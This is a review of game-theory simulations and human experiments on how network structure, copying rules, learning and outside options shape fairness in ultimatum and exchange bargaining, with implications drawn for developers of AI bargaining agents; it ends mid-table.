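Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, found that spatial structure leads to fair offers only if players can choose from finely enough spaced offers. Wedgwood's simulations of a reduced game, with offers of only 0.49 or 0.01, agree with this. Stingy players took over on the lattice, even though the full range of offers had produced averages above 0.3 there. An offer of 0.49 is too high for a small block of players making it to spread, and the population had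 no intermediate offers to try. Selection was also much weaker in these runs, so the missing offers may not fully explain the result.

On the ring with two partners, none of the three strategies in the reduced game won permanently. Strict players had a slight advantage over stingy ones where their patches met, because 0.49 is just below one half. But stingy players beat lenient ones, and lenient players could spread by chance among strict ones, as they do under full connection. An average taken at one moment would therefore depend on which strategy was ahead.

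A sparse network could therefore raise offers when agents can name any amount, yet show no benefit in a test where they can choose only between "fair" and "unfair".

The graph also matters less when players offer exactly what they would accept. Their offers move towards one half even in a fully connected population, and Sinatra and colleagues found the same on random graphs with an average of four partners. The graph can still change how varied the offers are. In lattice simulations by Iranzo and colleagues, patches with different offers could coexist indefinitely when there was no randomness in roles or copying. On random networks this variety disappeared, even when every player had the same number of partners.

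Dividing a population into groups also limits who meets whom. Schank and Miller found that groups favour generous offers when combined with limits on how fast agents can reproduce. Their effect therefore depends partly on how quickly successful strategies can multiply, which in an AI system would correspond to how often the developer replaces or retrains agents.

### Hubs

In most of the networks so far, every player has the same number of partners. Hubs have more partners and so take part in many more deals than other players. If players compare total earnings, a hub can look successful even when its strategy is poor.

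In a model by Sinatra and colleagues, players offer exactly what they would accept (p = q). A player picks one of its partners at random and may copy that partner if it has earned more in total. Suppose everyone offers one half except one hub, which has k_h partners. Each of the hub's partners has K other partners on average and earns 1 from each of them.

A selfish hub offers less than one half. Its partners refuse the offer, but the hub accepts theirs, so both sides earn 1/2 from the one deal that goes through. The hub earns k_h/2 in total and each partner earns K + 1/2. The hub does at least as well as its partners if

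k_h ≥ 2K + 1

With K = 4, a hub needs only nine partners. It makes no difference how low its offer is, because everyone refuses it anyway.

A generous hub offers p_h, which is more than one half, and refuses its partners' lower offers. It earns 1 − p_h from each partner, and each partner earns p_h from the hub. The hub does at least as well as its partners if

k_h(1 − p_h) ≥ K + p_h

which gives

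p_h ≤ (k_h − K)/(k_h + 1)

With K = 4, the limit is 0.5 for a hub with nine partners, 0.76 with 20 and 0.95 with 100. Sinatra and colleagues simplify it to 1 − K/k_h, which is close to the exact value for large hubs.

A large hub can therefore keep almost any strategy, fair or unfair. Its partners then begin to copy it, which makes the hub richer. Once they all share its strategy, both offers are accepted in every meeting and the hub earns k_h in total, while its partners earn only about K. The hub then has even less reason to change, and the rest of the population settles on whatever the hub happened to offer.

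Hubs have less freedom when players want the same amount in either role (p = 1 − q). If the rest of the population offers one half, a hub that offers less also demands more than one half, so no deal goes through in either direction and the hub earns nothing. Hubs have much more room to be generous. With K = 4, a hub with at least 11 partners can even give away the whole sum when it proposes and still earn as much as its partners, because it receives one half from each of them when they propose.

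In the simulations, hubs made the results less predictable. On scale-free networks, which have hubs, offers by players with p = q still centred on one half, but they varied much more than on random networks, and some were well above one half. Most of this variation was between runs. Within a single run, fewer strategies survived on a scale-free network than on a random one, because so many players had copied the hubs.

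The result of one run on a network with hubs may therefore reflect the hubs' starting strategies more than how the agents behave in general. A developer would need many runs, with different agents as hubs each time.

When offers and thresholds were independent, the most common offer was about 0.3 on both kinds of network. Nearly all offers on random networks were close to this value, while those on scale-free networks covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Most players offered more than they demanded, and responders on random networks accepted any offer above 0.4.

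An offer of 0.3 is much higher than the 0.10 in Wedgwood's random graph with four partners. The number of partners cannot explain the gap, because Sinatra's players also had four on average. One likely reason is that Sinatra's players copied strategies exactly, so no new strategies appeared after the start, and offers could not keep falling once the population had lost its variety. For players with independent offers and thresholds, Sinatra and colleagues compare the two networks only with each other, not with a fully connected population. The 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that having few partners raises offers.

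The hubs' advantage in this model comes from adding up earnings over all partners, which is separate from any bargaining power their position might give them. If a developer ranked agents by average profit per deal, a hub would not gain from having more deals. A selfish hub among players who offer one half would then rank below its partners, since it earns 0.5 per partner while they average about 0.9.

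### When both sides make demands at once

*Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) is the clearest experiment on fixed and changing partners, but it uses a different bargaining game. Two players divide ten dimes by naming their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise they get nothing.

Equal division is the only strategy that no small group of newcomers can match once everyone uses it. But a population can also get stuck in an unequal mix. If two thirds of players demand four dimes and one third demand six, both kinds earn an average of four. A newcomer who demands five gets a deal only with those who demand four, so averages about 3.3.

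Alexander and Skyrms first simulated strangers who meet at random in a very large population. Of 100,000 runs from random starting points, 62 per cent ended with everyone demanding half. Another 27 per cent ended with some demanding four and others six, and almost all the rest ended in more unequal mixes.

They then placed 10,000 players on a lattice, where each bargained with its eight neighbours and copied the most successful of them. More than 99.5 per cent of runs ended in equal division. Reaching it took about 16 generations on average, while strangers took 46 to reach a stable outcome. In every run that did not end in equal division, fewer than 17 players had started by demanding half.

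Equal division won in 99.7 per cent of runs when players had eight fixed neighbours. In a further set of 10,000 runs, players still had eight partners but drew new ones from the whole population in each generation. Equal division then won in only 68 per cent of runs, close to the figure for strangers, so the number of partners does not explain the difference. Letting players sometimes copy successful neighbours other than the best one barely changed either figure.

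The runs with new partners are a form of rewired control, in which agents keep the same number of partners but have no lasting neighbourhood. They are stricter than Kuperman and Risau Gusman's swaps, which changed the network but then let players keep their new partners. In Alexander and Skyrms's control, players also copied from their temporary partners, so the control removes lasting neighbourhoods from bargaining and learning at once.

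Fair players spread because those inside a patch meet only other fair players. A player who demands five and has eight neighbours who do the same earns 40 dimes. A player just outside the straight edge of a patch who demands six gets nothing from the three fair players next to it, and earns only 30 even if its other five neighbours all demand four. The fair players opposite earn 35 and have neighbours behind them who earn 40, so they have no reason to switch.

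Greedier players can spread into the fair patch for a while. A player who demands nine and has five neighbours who demand one earns 45, which is more than anyone in the fair patch earns, so all its neighbours copy it. But players who demand nine get nothing from each other, so their earnings collapse, and the fair patch soon grows larger than it was before.

Alexander and Skyrms also ran the lattice without any players who demanded half, which was five out of ten. The population ended up alternating between demands of four and six. When they then allowed occasional random changes, a small clump of players who demanded five was enough to take over the whole lattice.

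Fair splits arise more easily in this game than in the ultimatum game, because nobody sees an offer before deciding what to accept. A greedy demand fails automatically against a fair one, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game has to give up money to refuse a greedy offer. This is why strangers often reach equal division in this game but drive offers close to zero in the ultimatum game.

The two games are most alike when ultimatum players want the same share in either role (p = 1 − q). A deal then goes through in both games if the two demands add up to no more than the whole sum. The only difference is that the responder gets anything left over in the ultimatum game, while in the other game it is lost. A developer whose agents submit sealed demands can therefore expect results closer to those of Alexander and Skyrms. If the agents respond to offers they have seen, the lower figures from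 the ultimatum simulations are the better guide.

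## Specify how agents revise their offers, because the rule can reverse the effect

On a square lattice where every player bargains with four fixed neighbours, the average offer can settle at 40 per cent of the sum or fall to 1.5 per cent, depending on how players choose whom to copy. Iranzo and colleagues found both results with the same game and starting conditions. In most of the ultimatum simulations described so far, a player's chance of passing on its strategy rises smoothly with its earnings. Deployed agents may revise their offers differently, or not at all, so a developer cannot predict their offers from the graph alone.

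### Four ways to revise an offer

Suppose an agent has earned 2.0 in the latest round, and its four neighbours have earned 1.8, 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0. It could respond in any of these ways:

- Copy the best-paid neighbour. The agent takes over the strategy that earned 3.0. It would keep its own only if no neighbour had earned more.
- Copy a better-paid neighbour with some probability. The agent picks one neighbour at random and considers copying it only if it earned more. In the version that Iranzo and colleagues use, the probability of copying is the gap in earnings divided by twice the number of neighbours. If the agent happens to pick the neighbour that earned 3.0, it copies with probability 1/8. Over all four possible picks, it changes its strategy less than 5 per cent of the time.
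- Learn from its own rewards. The agent ignores what others earn. It keeps an estimate of how well each offer and each threshold has worked for it, and usually chooses the one with the highest estimate.
- Respond to remembered partners. The agent looks at what its partners demanded last time and makes the offer that would have earned it the most.

All four have counterparts in AI systems. A developer who overwrites each agent's instructions with those of its most profitable neighbour makes the agents copy the best. Retraining each agent on its own deals makes it learn from its own rewards. A language model that keeps notes on each partner in its prompt can respond to remembered partners without being retrained.

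### Copying the best neighbour or merely a better one

Iranzo and colleagues placed 1,600 players on a 40 by 40 lattice, with offers and thresholds that could change independently. They ran each setting 10,000 times, for up to 40,000 generations. Besides the copying rule, they varied two sources of chance, copying errors and the assignment of roles. Players copied either exactly or with an error of at most 0.001. Each pair of neighbours played twice, and they either took one turn each as proposer or drew roles at random each time, so one player could propose twice.

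| Whom players copy | Roles | Copies | Mean offer | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neighbour | One turn each | Slightly changed | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Best neighbour | Random | Slightly changed | 0.336 | 0.330 |
| Better neighbour, with some probability | One turn each | Slightly changed | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Better neighbour, with some probability | Random | Slightly changed | 0.377 | 0.357 |
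| Better neighbour, with some probability | One turn each | Exact | 0.404 | 0.366 |

Very low offers disappear early in every setting. At the start, offers and thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a player who offers nothing and accepts anything earns 1/2 per meeting, which is also the average. Once offers and thresholds above 1/2 have died out, that player earns only 1/4, while the average is still 1/2. After very low offers disappear, only copying errors can bring them back.

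The players who do well at this stage have thresholds close to their offers. Iranzo and colleagues explain this by asking when a player out-earns a single neighbour, since on a lattice it competes with only a few. They assume that nobody offers more than one half and that the neighbours' strategies are still spread evenly. They also leave out neighbours with whom one of the two deals typically fails. The chance of coming out ahead is then proportional to

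p(1/2 − p)

which is greatest at p = 1/4. The chance of falling behind is zero if the threshold equals the offer. If they include every neighbour, the best strategy is to offer and demand one half. This rough argument puts offers between 1/4 and 1/2, and the averages in the table fall in that range in every setting except one.

In that one setting, offers keep falling after the population has settled. Suppose everyone offers about p and demands almost as much. Because copies differ slightly, about half of all offers fall just short of the responder's threshold, and an ordinary player earns about 1/2 from each ordinary neighbour. A player with a slightly lower threshold accepts all four offers it receives, earning 4p. About half of its own offers succeed, earning it another 2(1 − p), for a total of 2 + 2p.

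Each of its neighbours earns 3/2 from three ordinary players. The neighbour also gets 1 − p from the offer that the new player always accepts, and p/2 on average from the new player's own offer. The new player is ahead if

2 + 2p > 5/2 − p/2

which means p > 1/5, the limit that Iranzo and colleagues give. At p = 0.3, the new player earns 2.6 and its neighbours 2.35. If they all copy the best-paid player, the lower threshold spreads to them at once, and slightly lower offers then begin to succeed. Repeated many times, this takes the whole population down. The calculation does not explain the last part of the fall, because below 0.2 the new player no longer has an advantage on average.

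When copying is probabilistic, a gap of 0.25 has little effect. A neighbour picks the new player with probability 1/4 and then copies it with probability 0.25/8, so on average it copies the new player less than once in a hundred generations. Random roles also obscure the gap. At an offer of 0.3, a player earns 0.4 more from a successful turn as proposer than from one as responder, so luck in drawing roles outweighs the advantage of the lower threshold. Iranzo and colleagues conclude that offers stay high on the lattice because this slow second stage of evolution never starts.

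The slide also happens only if players' offers and acceptance thresholds can change separately. When players had to offer exactly what they would accept, the same setting produced 0.500 instead of 0.015.

A developer could cause this slide by regularly replacing each agent's instructions with a lightly edited copy of its most profitable neighbour's, at least if profits depend little on luck. If each agent's profit comes from a few deals of very different value, the result should be closer to the other rows of the table. Noise had a similar effect in the fully connected simulations by Rand and colleagues. So a noisy, fully connected test could produce higher offers than a sparse deployment with precise selection, which would reverse the graph's usual effect.

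Population size and the number of neighbours affect offers noticeably, but less than the copying rule does. With probabilistic copying and one turn each, the mean offer was 0.306 on a lattice of 100 players and 0.401 on one of 1,600. With random roles, it fell from 0.377 with four neighbours to 0.309 with eight. A later paper, *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game* (Iranzo, Floría and colleagues, 2012), showed that players also come to offer about what they would accept when each meets only a fraction of the population and roles change at random.

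### Round-number offers

The set of offers an agent can choose from is also part of the rule, because it determines how small a revision can be. Szolnoki and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into between 3 and 321 equal bands, and players on a lattice copied each other's bands for offers and thresholds. A player passed its strategy to a randomly chosen neighbour with a probability of 50 per cent if the two had earned the same, 73 per cent if the player had earned 0.1 more and 95 per cent if it had earned 0.3 more.

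With three or five bands, two strategies coexisted. Both had thresholds in the lowest band, and their offers were in the lowest band or the one above. With more bands, a single strategy took over the lattice, usually with a threshold one band below its offer. The table gives the midpoints of the bands that won in most cases.

| Number of bands | Offer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 and 0.30, about equally common | 0.10 |
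| 11 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 161 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Szolnoki and colleagues got much the same results when they reconnected a tenth of the links to random players, which leaves most of each neighbourhood in place.

An agent that offers only multiples of ten per cent has 11 options, and one that uses multiples of five has 21. If such agents copied each other in this way, a sparse network might lead them to offer about 30 or 40 per cent instead of nearly 50. The comparison is approximate because the model uses bands and the agents would use exact figures. The relevant options are the ones agents actually use, since a language model that is free to name any amount may still choose only 30, 40 or 50 per cent.

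Round numbers can also raise offers under full connection, as in Schank and Miller's simulations. Rounding can therefore bring the two networks' results closer together from both directions, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the network has little effect on the agents.

A coarse menu of offers does less harm if players offer what they would accept. *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2012) reports that when every player did this, the fair strategy won on a lattice with only five offer levels. But adding one strategy with an acceptance threshold below its own offer stopped the fair strategy from taking over, unless the added strategy offered more than 0.82. The added strategy could do this without beating the fair one directly, by helping less fair strategies survive. A single agent with a different design, added after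 the test, could therefore change the outcome for the rest.

### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Fair splits can also arise between two agents that copy nobody and have no network around them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, showed this with Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a table of values, written Q(s, a), which estimate how much it will earn from now on if it takes action a in situation s. After each round it updates the value it has just used:

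Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is what the agent has just earned, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in its table for the new situation. The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and the discount factor γ determines how much future earnings count. Suppose an agent's value for offering half is 2.0, it earns 0.5 from the offer, and its highest value for the new situation is 3.0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new value for offering half is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 2.7), or 2.12.

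*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) models two agents that take turns as proposer. The offer and the acceptance threshold can each be low, one half or high, and both agents know the offer and threshold from the previous round. They usually choose the action with the highest value but pick one at random in 1 per cent of rounds to keep trying alternatives. With a low offer of 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, most pairs settled on offering and demanding half, and the rest settled on the low offer. For learners like these, about 85 per cent of choices were fair.

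Refusing a low offer is an investment for such an agent. A responder that receives 0.3 in every round values this income at 0.3/(1 − γ), which is 3 when γ is 0.9. If it refuses once and the proposer then offers half from the next round on, the responder values the result at 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. For any low offer l, refusing once is worth it if

γ/2 > l

or γ > 2l. This simple calculation assumes that the proposer gives in after one refusal, but it fits the simulations surprisingly well. With a low offer of 0.3, the limit is γ = 0.6, and Zheng and colleagues found fair and low splits about equally common at a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.12. With γ = 0.9, the limit is a low offer of 0.45, and the two outcomes were again about equally common there. Agents that care little about the future accept the low offer.

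A high learning rate also prevented stable fair splits, because the agents forgot earlier rounds too quickly to develop consistent responses.

Zheng and colleagues then placed 50 learners on a one-dimensional lattice with two neighbours each. The learners chose the fair strategy more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as isolated pairs did. This is to be expected, because each learner kept separate tables for its two neighbours and so treated each relationship as its own game. The sparse graph preserved the conditions for fair splits but did not itself create the splits.

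Zheng and colleagues did not run a fully connected version. If agents kept a separate table for each partner and met each one often enough, full connection should make little difference. But if they pooled their experience of all partners, an agent that refused a low offer would lose what it was offered, while most of the benefit would go to others who met the same proposer later. How often each pair meets, and whether agents can recognise each other, may therefore matter more for these learners than the shape of the network.

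The process is also very slow. Eliminating the strategies that led to failed deals took about 60,000 rounds, and Zheng and colleagues measured the main results after 100 million. Few deployed agents will bargain that many times with the same partner. A language model might work out much sooner that refusing could benefit it, but these simulations are not evidence that it would.

The outcome can depend on what the proposer remembers. In the main models, proposers know the responder's last threshold, which real bargainers usually keep private. When Zhang and colleagues let the proposer remember only its own last offer, fair splits between agents that cared only about money disappeared, and both sides settled on the low offer. Fair splits returned when the responder received a large enough extra reward for equal earnings, even though the proposer still cared only about money. A developer who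 shortens an agent's notes on past deals could therefore change its offers even if its goals and network stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues also gave both agents a reward for equal earnings. When this reward had a moderate weight, proposers always offered half, but more than half the time responders would have accepted less. The offers alone would suggest a firm norm of fair splits, even though most responders would not have enforced it.

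Other ways of learning from rewards have given similar results. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study on a two-dimensional lattice in which learners could raise, lower or keep their offers and thresholds. Their offers were fairer than those of players who imitated each other. The reviewers also caution that few experiments have directly tested whether people learn this way, and that other models of learning may fit human behaviour just as well.

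### What people do on networks

Experiments with people are a useful check because people do not follow a rule chosen by a modeller. The largest of these experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player earns more by defecting whenever the other cooperates, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Many models predict that networks help cooperation in this game, much as they raise offers in the ultimatum game, because successful players can form patches and spread as others copy them.

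For *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues recruited 1,229 people and placed 625 on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an uneven network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. Each round, people chose one action for all their neighbours, then saw what those neighbours had done and earned.

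Cooperation began at around 60 per cent on both networks, dropped quickly to about 40 per cent and then declined slowly to about 30 per cent. The two curves were nearly identical. The experimenters also ran a rewired control, with new neighbours in every round. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who had language models replay the experiment, give the human averages over all rounds:

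| Network | Fixed neighbours | New neighbours each round |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8 per cent | 29.2 per cent |
| Uneven network | 40.5 per cent | 32.2 per cent |

Fixed neighbours may have helped a little, but the same people played both phases in sequence, so experience could also explain the gap.

People's choices depended on how many of their neighbours had cooperated and on their own previous choice. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated, while those who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate. Choices did not depend on how much more cooperating or defecting neighbours had earned, although this information was on the screen. If people ignore earnings in this way, a group of successful cooperators cannot spread by others imitating its success.

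Earlier simulations had predicted this result. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) replaced payoff copying with the behaviour people had shown in a previous lattice experiment. Cooperation was then the same on a network as in a well-mixed population.

Other experiments had similar results. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people on fixed and changing lattices. People cooperated far less than the models had predicted. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), groups of 24 people contributed to shared funds on five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random graph. The network had no significant effect on average contributions.

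However, imitation could account for about 62 per cent of changes in strategy in an experiment cited in the review by Zheng and colleagues. These games also don't show what happens in the ultimatum game, where a responder can refuse one stingy partner without punishing the others. In the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, anyone who wanted to punish one neighbour had to defect against all of them.

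Han, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of communities and diversity in social networks*, ran the ultimatum game itself on networks. They recruited four groups of 50 people, half of them proposers and half responders, and kept these roles fixed for at least 60 rounds. Proposers dealt only with responders. Each proposer offered all their partners the same amount out of 100, and each responder set a single minimum acceptable offer for all their partners.

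In one group, everyone had four fixed partners, and in another, people had between two and six. Each had its own rewired control. After each round, people saw what their partners had offered or demanded, but not which partner had done what.

| Group | Mean offer | Spread of offers (standard deviation) | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed partners | 44.9 | 5.9 | 36.4 |
| Control with four new partners | 40.3 | 1.6 | 31.7 |
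| Two to six fixed partners | 38.9 | 8.3 | 32.8 |
| Control with two to six new partners | 40.7 | 2.3 | 31.5 |

The mean offer was higher with fixed partners in one comparison and lower in the other. Each condition had only one group, so such small differences could easily come from the particular people in the groups. The difference in spread was much larger, and offers varied more with fixed partners in both comparisons. With fixed partners, neighbouring proposers settled on similar offers, but those offers differed from one part of the network to another. With new partners each round, all proposers drifted towards similar offers.

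The way proposers revised their offers explains this. Over half of them came to make the offer that would have earned the most against their partners' previous thresholds. Suppose a proposer's four partners demand 20, 30, 40 and 50. An offer of 20 satisfies one partner and earns 80, while offers of 30, 40 and 50 earn 140, 180 and 200, so the best offer is 50. If the partners demand 10, 20, 30 and 40, the best offer is 40. If the fourth partner demands 80 instead of 40, the best offer is 30, and that partner gets nothing.

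Demanding responders can therefore raise offers throughout their neighbourhood, as long as they do not ask for too much. Han and colleagues describe a responder that raised its threshold above the offers of all four of its proposers. Within four rounds, all four had raised their offers enough to make a deal. Responders' thresholds varied widely in every group, and the network had no clear effect on them.

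To check whether more varied responders explained the wider spread of offers in the fixed groups, Han and colleagues swapped the recorded thresholds between the fixed and control groups and recalculated the best offers. The spread was still larger with fixed partners. They also simulated networks with hubs, using the human responders' recorded thresholds and proposers who always made the best offer. With 100 players and an average of four partners each, the mean offer was 41.3 whether partners were fixed or changing, but the standard deviation was 5.4 with fixed partners and 2.1 with changing ones.

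Agents that adjust their offers to remembered partners could produce the same pattern. A developer who compared only average offers would then see no effect of the network, even though some agents were getting much worse deals than others. In the group with two to six fixed partners, proposers one standard deviation below and above the mean offered about 31 and 47, compared with about 38 and 43 in the matching control.

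## Separate fairness norms from bargaining power that comes from position

In the evolutionary models described so far, each agent deals with all its neighbours, and refusing one of them does not affect its other deals. Many real agents can close only some of the deals open to them. A supplier with one shipment, for example, can hold out for the best price any of its buyers will pay. The evolutionary models leave out this source of bargaining power. A sparse network usually gives some agents more alternatives than others, which lets them demand more. Splits may then be less equal than under full connection, even though having few neighbours raises offers in many of the evolutionary models.

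### Outside options and balanced outcomes

An agent's outside option is the most it could get elsewhere if its current deal fell through. Suppose agents i and j can divide a sum v, and their outside options are dᵢ and dⱼ. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in bargaining theory, gives each agent its outside option and splits the rest equally:

xᵢ = dᵢ + (v − dᵢ − dⱼ)/2

If the sum is 1 and neither agent has an alternative, each gets 0.5. If one of them could get 0.4 elsewhere, it gets 0.7.

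On a network, outside options depend on other agents' deals. To win over an agent that earns 0.6 from someone else, a newcomer must offer it at least 0.6 and can keep at most 0.4. An outcome is stable if no two connected agents could both do better by leaving their current deals for each other. A stable outcome is balanced if every pair that deals splits the sum by the formula above.

*Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (Rong and Tang, 2026) traces this idea to Rochford in 1984 and to the sociologists Cook and Yamagishi in 1992. *Balanced outcomes in social exchange networks* (Kleinberg and Tardos, 2008) brought it into computer science with an efficient method for finding all the balanced outcomes of a network, and showed that at least one always exists where buyers deal only with sellers.

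Two small networks show how it works. In both, every deal is worth 1 and each agent can close only one.

In a line of three, A and C can each deal only with B. Suppose B deals with A. C is left with nothing and would accept any positive amount, so B's outside option is 1 and A's is 0. The formula gives

x_B = 1 + (1 − 1 − 0)/2 = 1

and A gets nothing. B gets there by playing the other two off against each other. If A offers 0.6, C can offer 0.7, and so on until almost nothing is left for whichever of them wins.

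In a line of four, A is connected to B, B to C, and C to D. A deals with B, and C deals with D. A and D have no alternative, so their outside options are 0. B could turn to C but would have to leave C at least x_C, so B's outside option is 1 − x_C. This gives

x_B = (1 − x_C) + [1 − (1 − x_C)]/2 = 1 − x_C/2

By the same reasoning, x_C = 1 − x_B/2. Substituting this into the first equation gives

x_B = 1/2 + x_B/4

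so x_B = 2/3. The two inner agents get 2/3 each and the two outer agents get 1/3.

Agents can reach such an outcome without knowing the whole network. If B and C both start at 0.5 and keep recalculating from each other's latest share, their shares move to 0.75, 0.625, 0.69 and 0.66, approaching 2/3. Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues showed in *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (2009) that simple local adjustments can lead to a balanced outcome. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (2010) describes a process in which agents use estimates of their best alternatives to reach a balanced outcome quickly whenever one exists.

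The inner agents lose their advantage when every agent can deal with every other. Suppose there are four agents and one of them gets less than 1/2. The two agents in the other deal share 1, so at least one of them gets 1/2 or less. That agent and the underpaid one together get less than 1, so both would gain by dealing with each other instead. The only stable outcome is therefore 1/2 each, and the same is true for any larger even number of agents.

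Competition alone could therefore produce equal splits in a fully connected test, even among agents that care only about their own earnings. If the developer then removed three of the six connections, leaving the four agents in a line, they might settle on splits of 2/3 and 1/3.

The result also depends on the number of agents. If five fully connected agents can each make only one deal, one agent is left out and can always offer someone a better deal, so no outcome is stable. If three buyers face two sellers, the buyer left out bids up the price until the sellers get everything, even though every buyer can reach every seller.

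### Is the threat to leave credible?

Rong and Tang question B's 2/3 share in the line of four. B gets more than half from A by threatening to deal with C instead. But if A and B broke off, B, C and D would form a line of three with C in the middle, and B would get nothing. If A realises this, B's threat is empty and the two should split equally. In a line of only A, B and C, B's threat is real because C has no other partner.

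*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested a related idea with people. If bargainers think strategically, an outside option should affect the deal only if they would take it. An agent that can get 0.5 from its current partner would not leave for 0.3, so the option should not change its share. The Nash formula would instead raise that share to 0.65. The strategic prediction performed well compared with the formula.

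It also matters whether agents that miss one deal can wait for another. In Manea (2011), in *Bargaining in Stationary Networks*, new agents with the same connections take the places of those that close a deal and leave. In each period, chance picks a connected pair and decides which of the two proposes a split. Each meeting gives both sides the same expected gain over waiting. In the line of three, B takes part in both pairs, so it expects as much as A and C combined:

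x_B = x_A + x_C

When agents are very patient, the two shares in each deal add up to 1, so A and C each get 1 − x_B. Then x_B = 2(1 − x_B), and B gets 2/3 instead of everything.

| Network | Balanced outcome | Only credible threats count | New agents replace those that leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of three | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Line of four | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

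All three theories predict an advantage for the middle agent in the line of three, but they differ on whether position matters at all in the line of four. A developer whose agents receive a steady stream of tasks should probably expect results closer to those in the last column than to those in the first.

Having the most partners does not guarantee the most power. In one of Manea's examples, four sellers each have two buyers who can deal with nobody else, and a ninth buyer can deal with all four sellers. The ninth buyer has more partners than anyone, but no seller needs it. In this model, each seller gets 9/13 of a deal and every buyer, including the ninth, gets 4/13.

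### How people split when they can choose partners

Sociologists have studied this kind of bargaining since the 1970s as exchange-network theory. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews the experiments. In 1978, Cook and Emerson compared networks in which all positions had equally valuable deals with networks in which deals with the central person were worth more. Differences in earnings between the centre and the edge almost disappeared in the equal networks but persisted in the others.

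Theories that predict the exact split have done less well. Neuhofer and colleagues report that Willer and Emanuelson compared ten such theories in 2008, and the one behind balanced outcomes ranked ninth.

*A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010) reports one of the largest such experiments, with 36 people on networks of 36 positions. They played 54 one-minute games, which covered 18 combinations of network and limits on how many deals each person could close. Each deal was worth $2. Two connected people could each post the percentage they wanted, and they could close the deal once their demands added up to 100%. They could also see how many partners each neighbour had, how many deals that neighbour could close, and the best offers the neighbour had.

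When deals were limited, people closed 1,271 of them and split 423 (33 per cent) exactly equally. The average split was about 60:40. In an earlier session without deal limits, on many of the same networks, 82 per cent of deals were equal. This fits the theory, because an agent that can deal with all its partners doesn't gain another deal by refusing one of them.

The clearest evidence comes from a grid that wrapped around at the edges, so that everyone had four partners. Only the deal limits varied:

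| Deal limits | Average gap between the two shares |
|---|---|
| Everyone can close one deal | 0.09 |
| Rows alternate between one deal and three | 0.13 |
| People with one deal have only partners with three, and vice versa | 0.36 |

A gap of 0.09 is a split of about 54:46, and a gap of 0.36 is about 68:32. Having to choose between partners therefore reduced equality only a little when everyone was in the same position. In the alternating rows, people who could close only one deal got 57 per cent in deals with people who could close three. Someone who needs three deals has to find three partners, so is less able to refuse any of them.

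In networks where people had different numbers of partners but could close only one deal each, those with more partners got larger shares (a correlation of 0.59), and those whose partners were well connected got smaller ones (−0.60). More distant connections also mattered. On one network, six people each had six partners, and each of those partners had seven. Three of the six got 57 per cent on average. The other three got only 35 per cent, because their partners could also turn to people with no other options. A developer who recorded only how many partners each agent and its partners had would miss this difference.

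People still split more equally than the theory of balanced outcomes predicts. In the games where players had different numbers of partners and could make only one deal each, the theory predicted at least 30 deals in which one side took 98 per cent or more. Only six deals were that unequal, and only ten gave one side more than 90 per cent.

The players closed about 92 per cent of possible deals. In 36 of the 54 games, two connected players could still have made a deal with each other when time ran out. Chakraborty and colleagues presume that these pairs could not agree on a split, and attribute more than half of the lost money to such failures.

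### Adding a single connection

*Bargaining and Network Structure* (Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette, 2005; published in a journal in 2007) reports an experiment on what happens when two separate markets become connected. Each of the 15 sessions had seven people. Three formed a line, with one buyer between two sellers, and the other four formed a group of two buyers and two sellers. Sellers first made offers to divide 2,500 units. If buyers refused, they made their own offers to divide a slightly smaller sum, and so on for up to six rounds. Anyone left without a deal received 200.

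After four of the ten periods, the experimenters added one connection between the groups. In some sessions, it joined the single buyer to a seller in the group of four. In theory this changes nothing, because two sellers were already competing for that buyer's only purchase. In the other sessions, it joined one of those two sellers to a buyer in the group of four. All four sellers in the network then competed for three buyers, and in theory every buyer gets 2,300.

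These are the average earnings in the group of four, from deals closed in the first round of bargaining:

| Position | Without the second kind of connection | With it | Theory with it |
|---|---|---|---|
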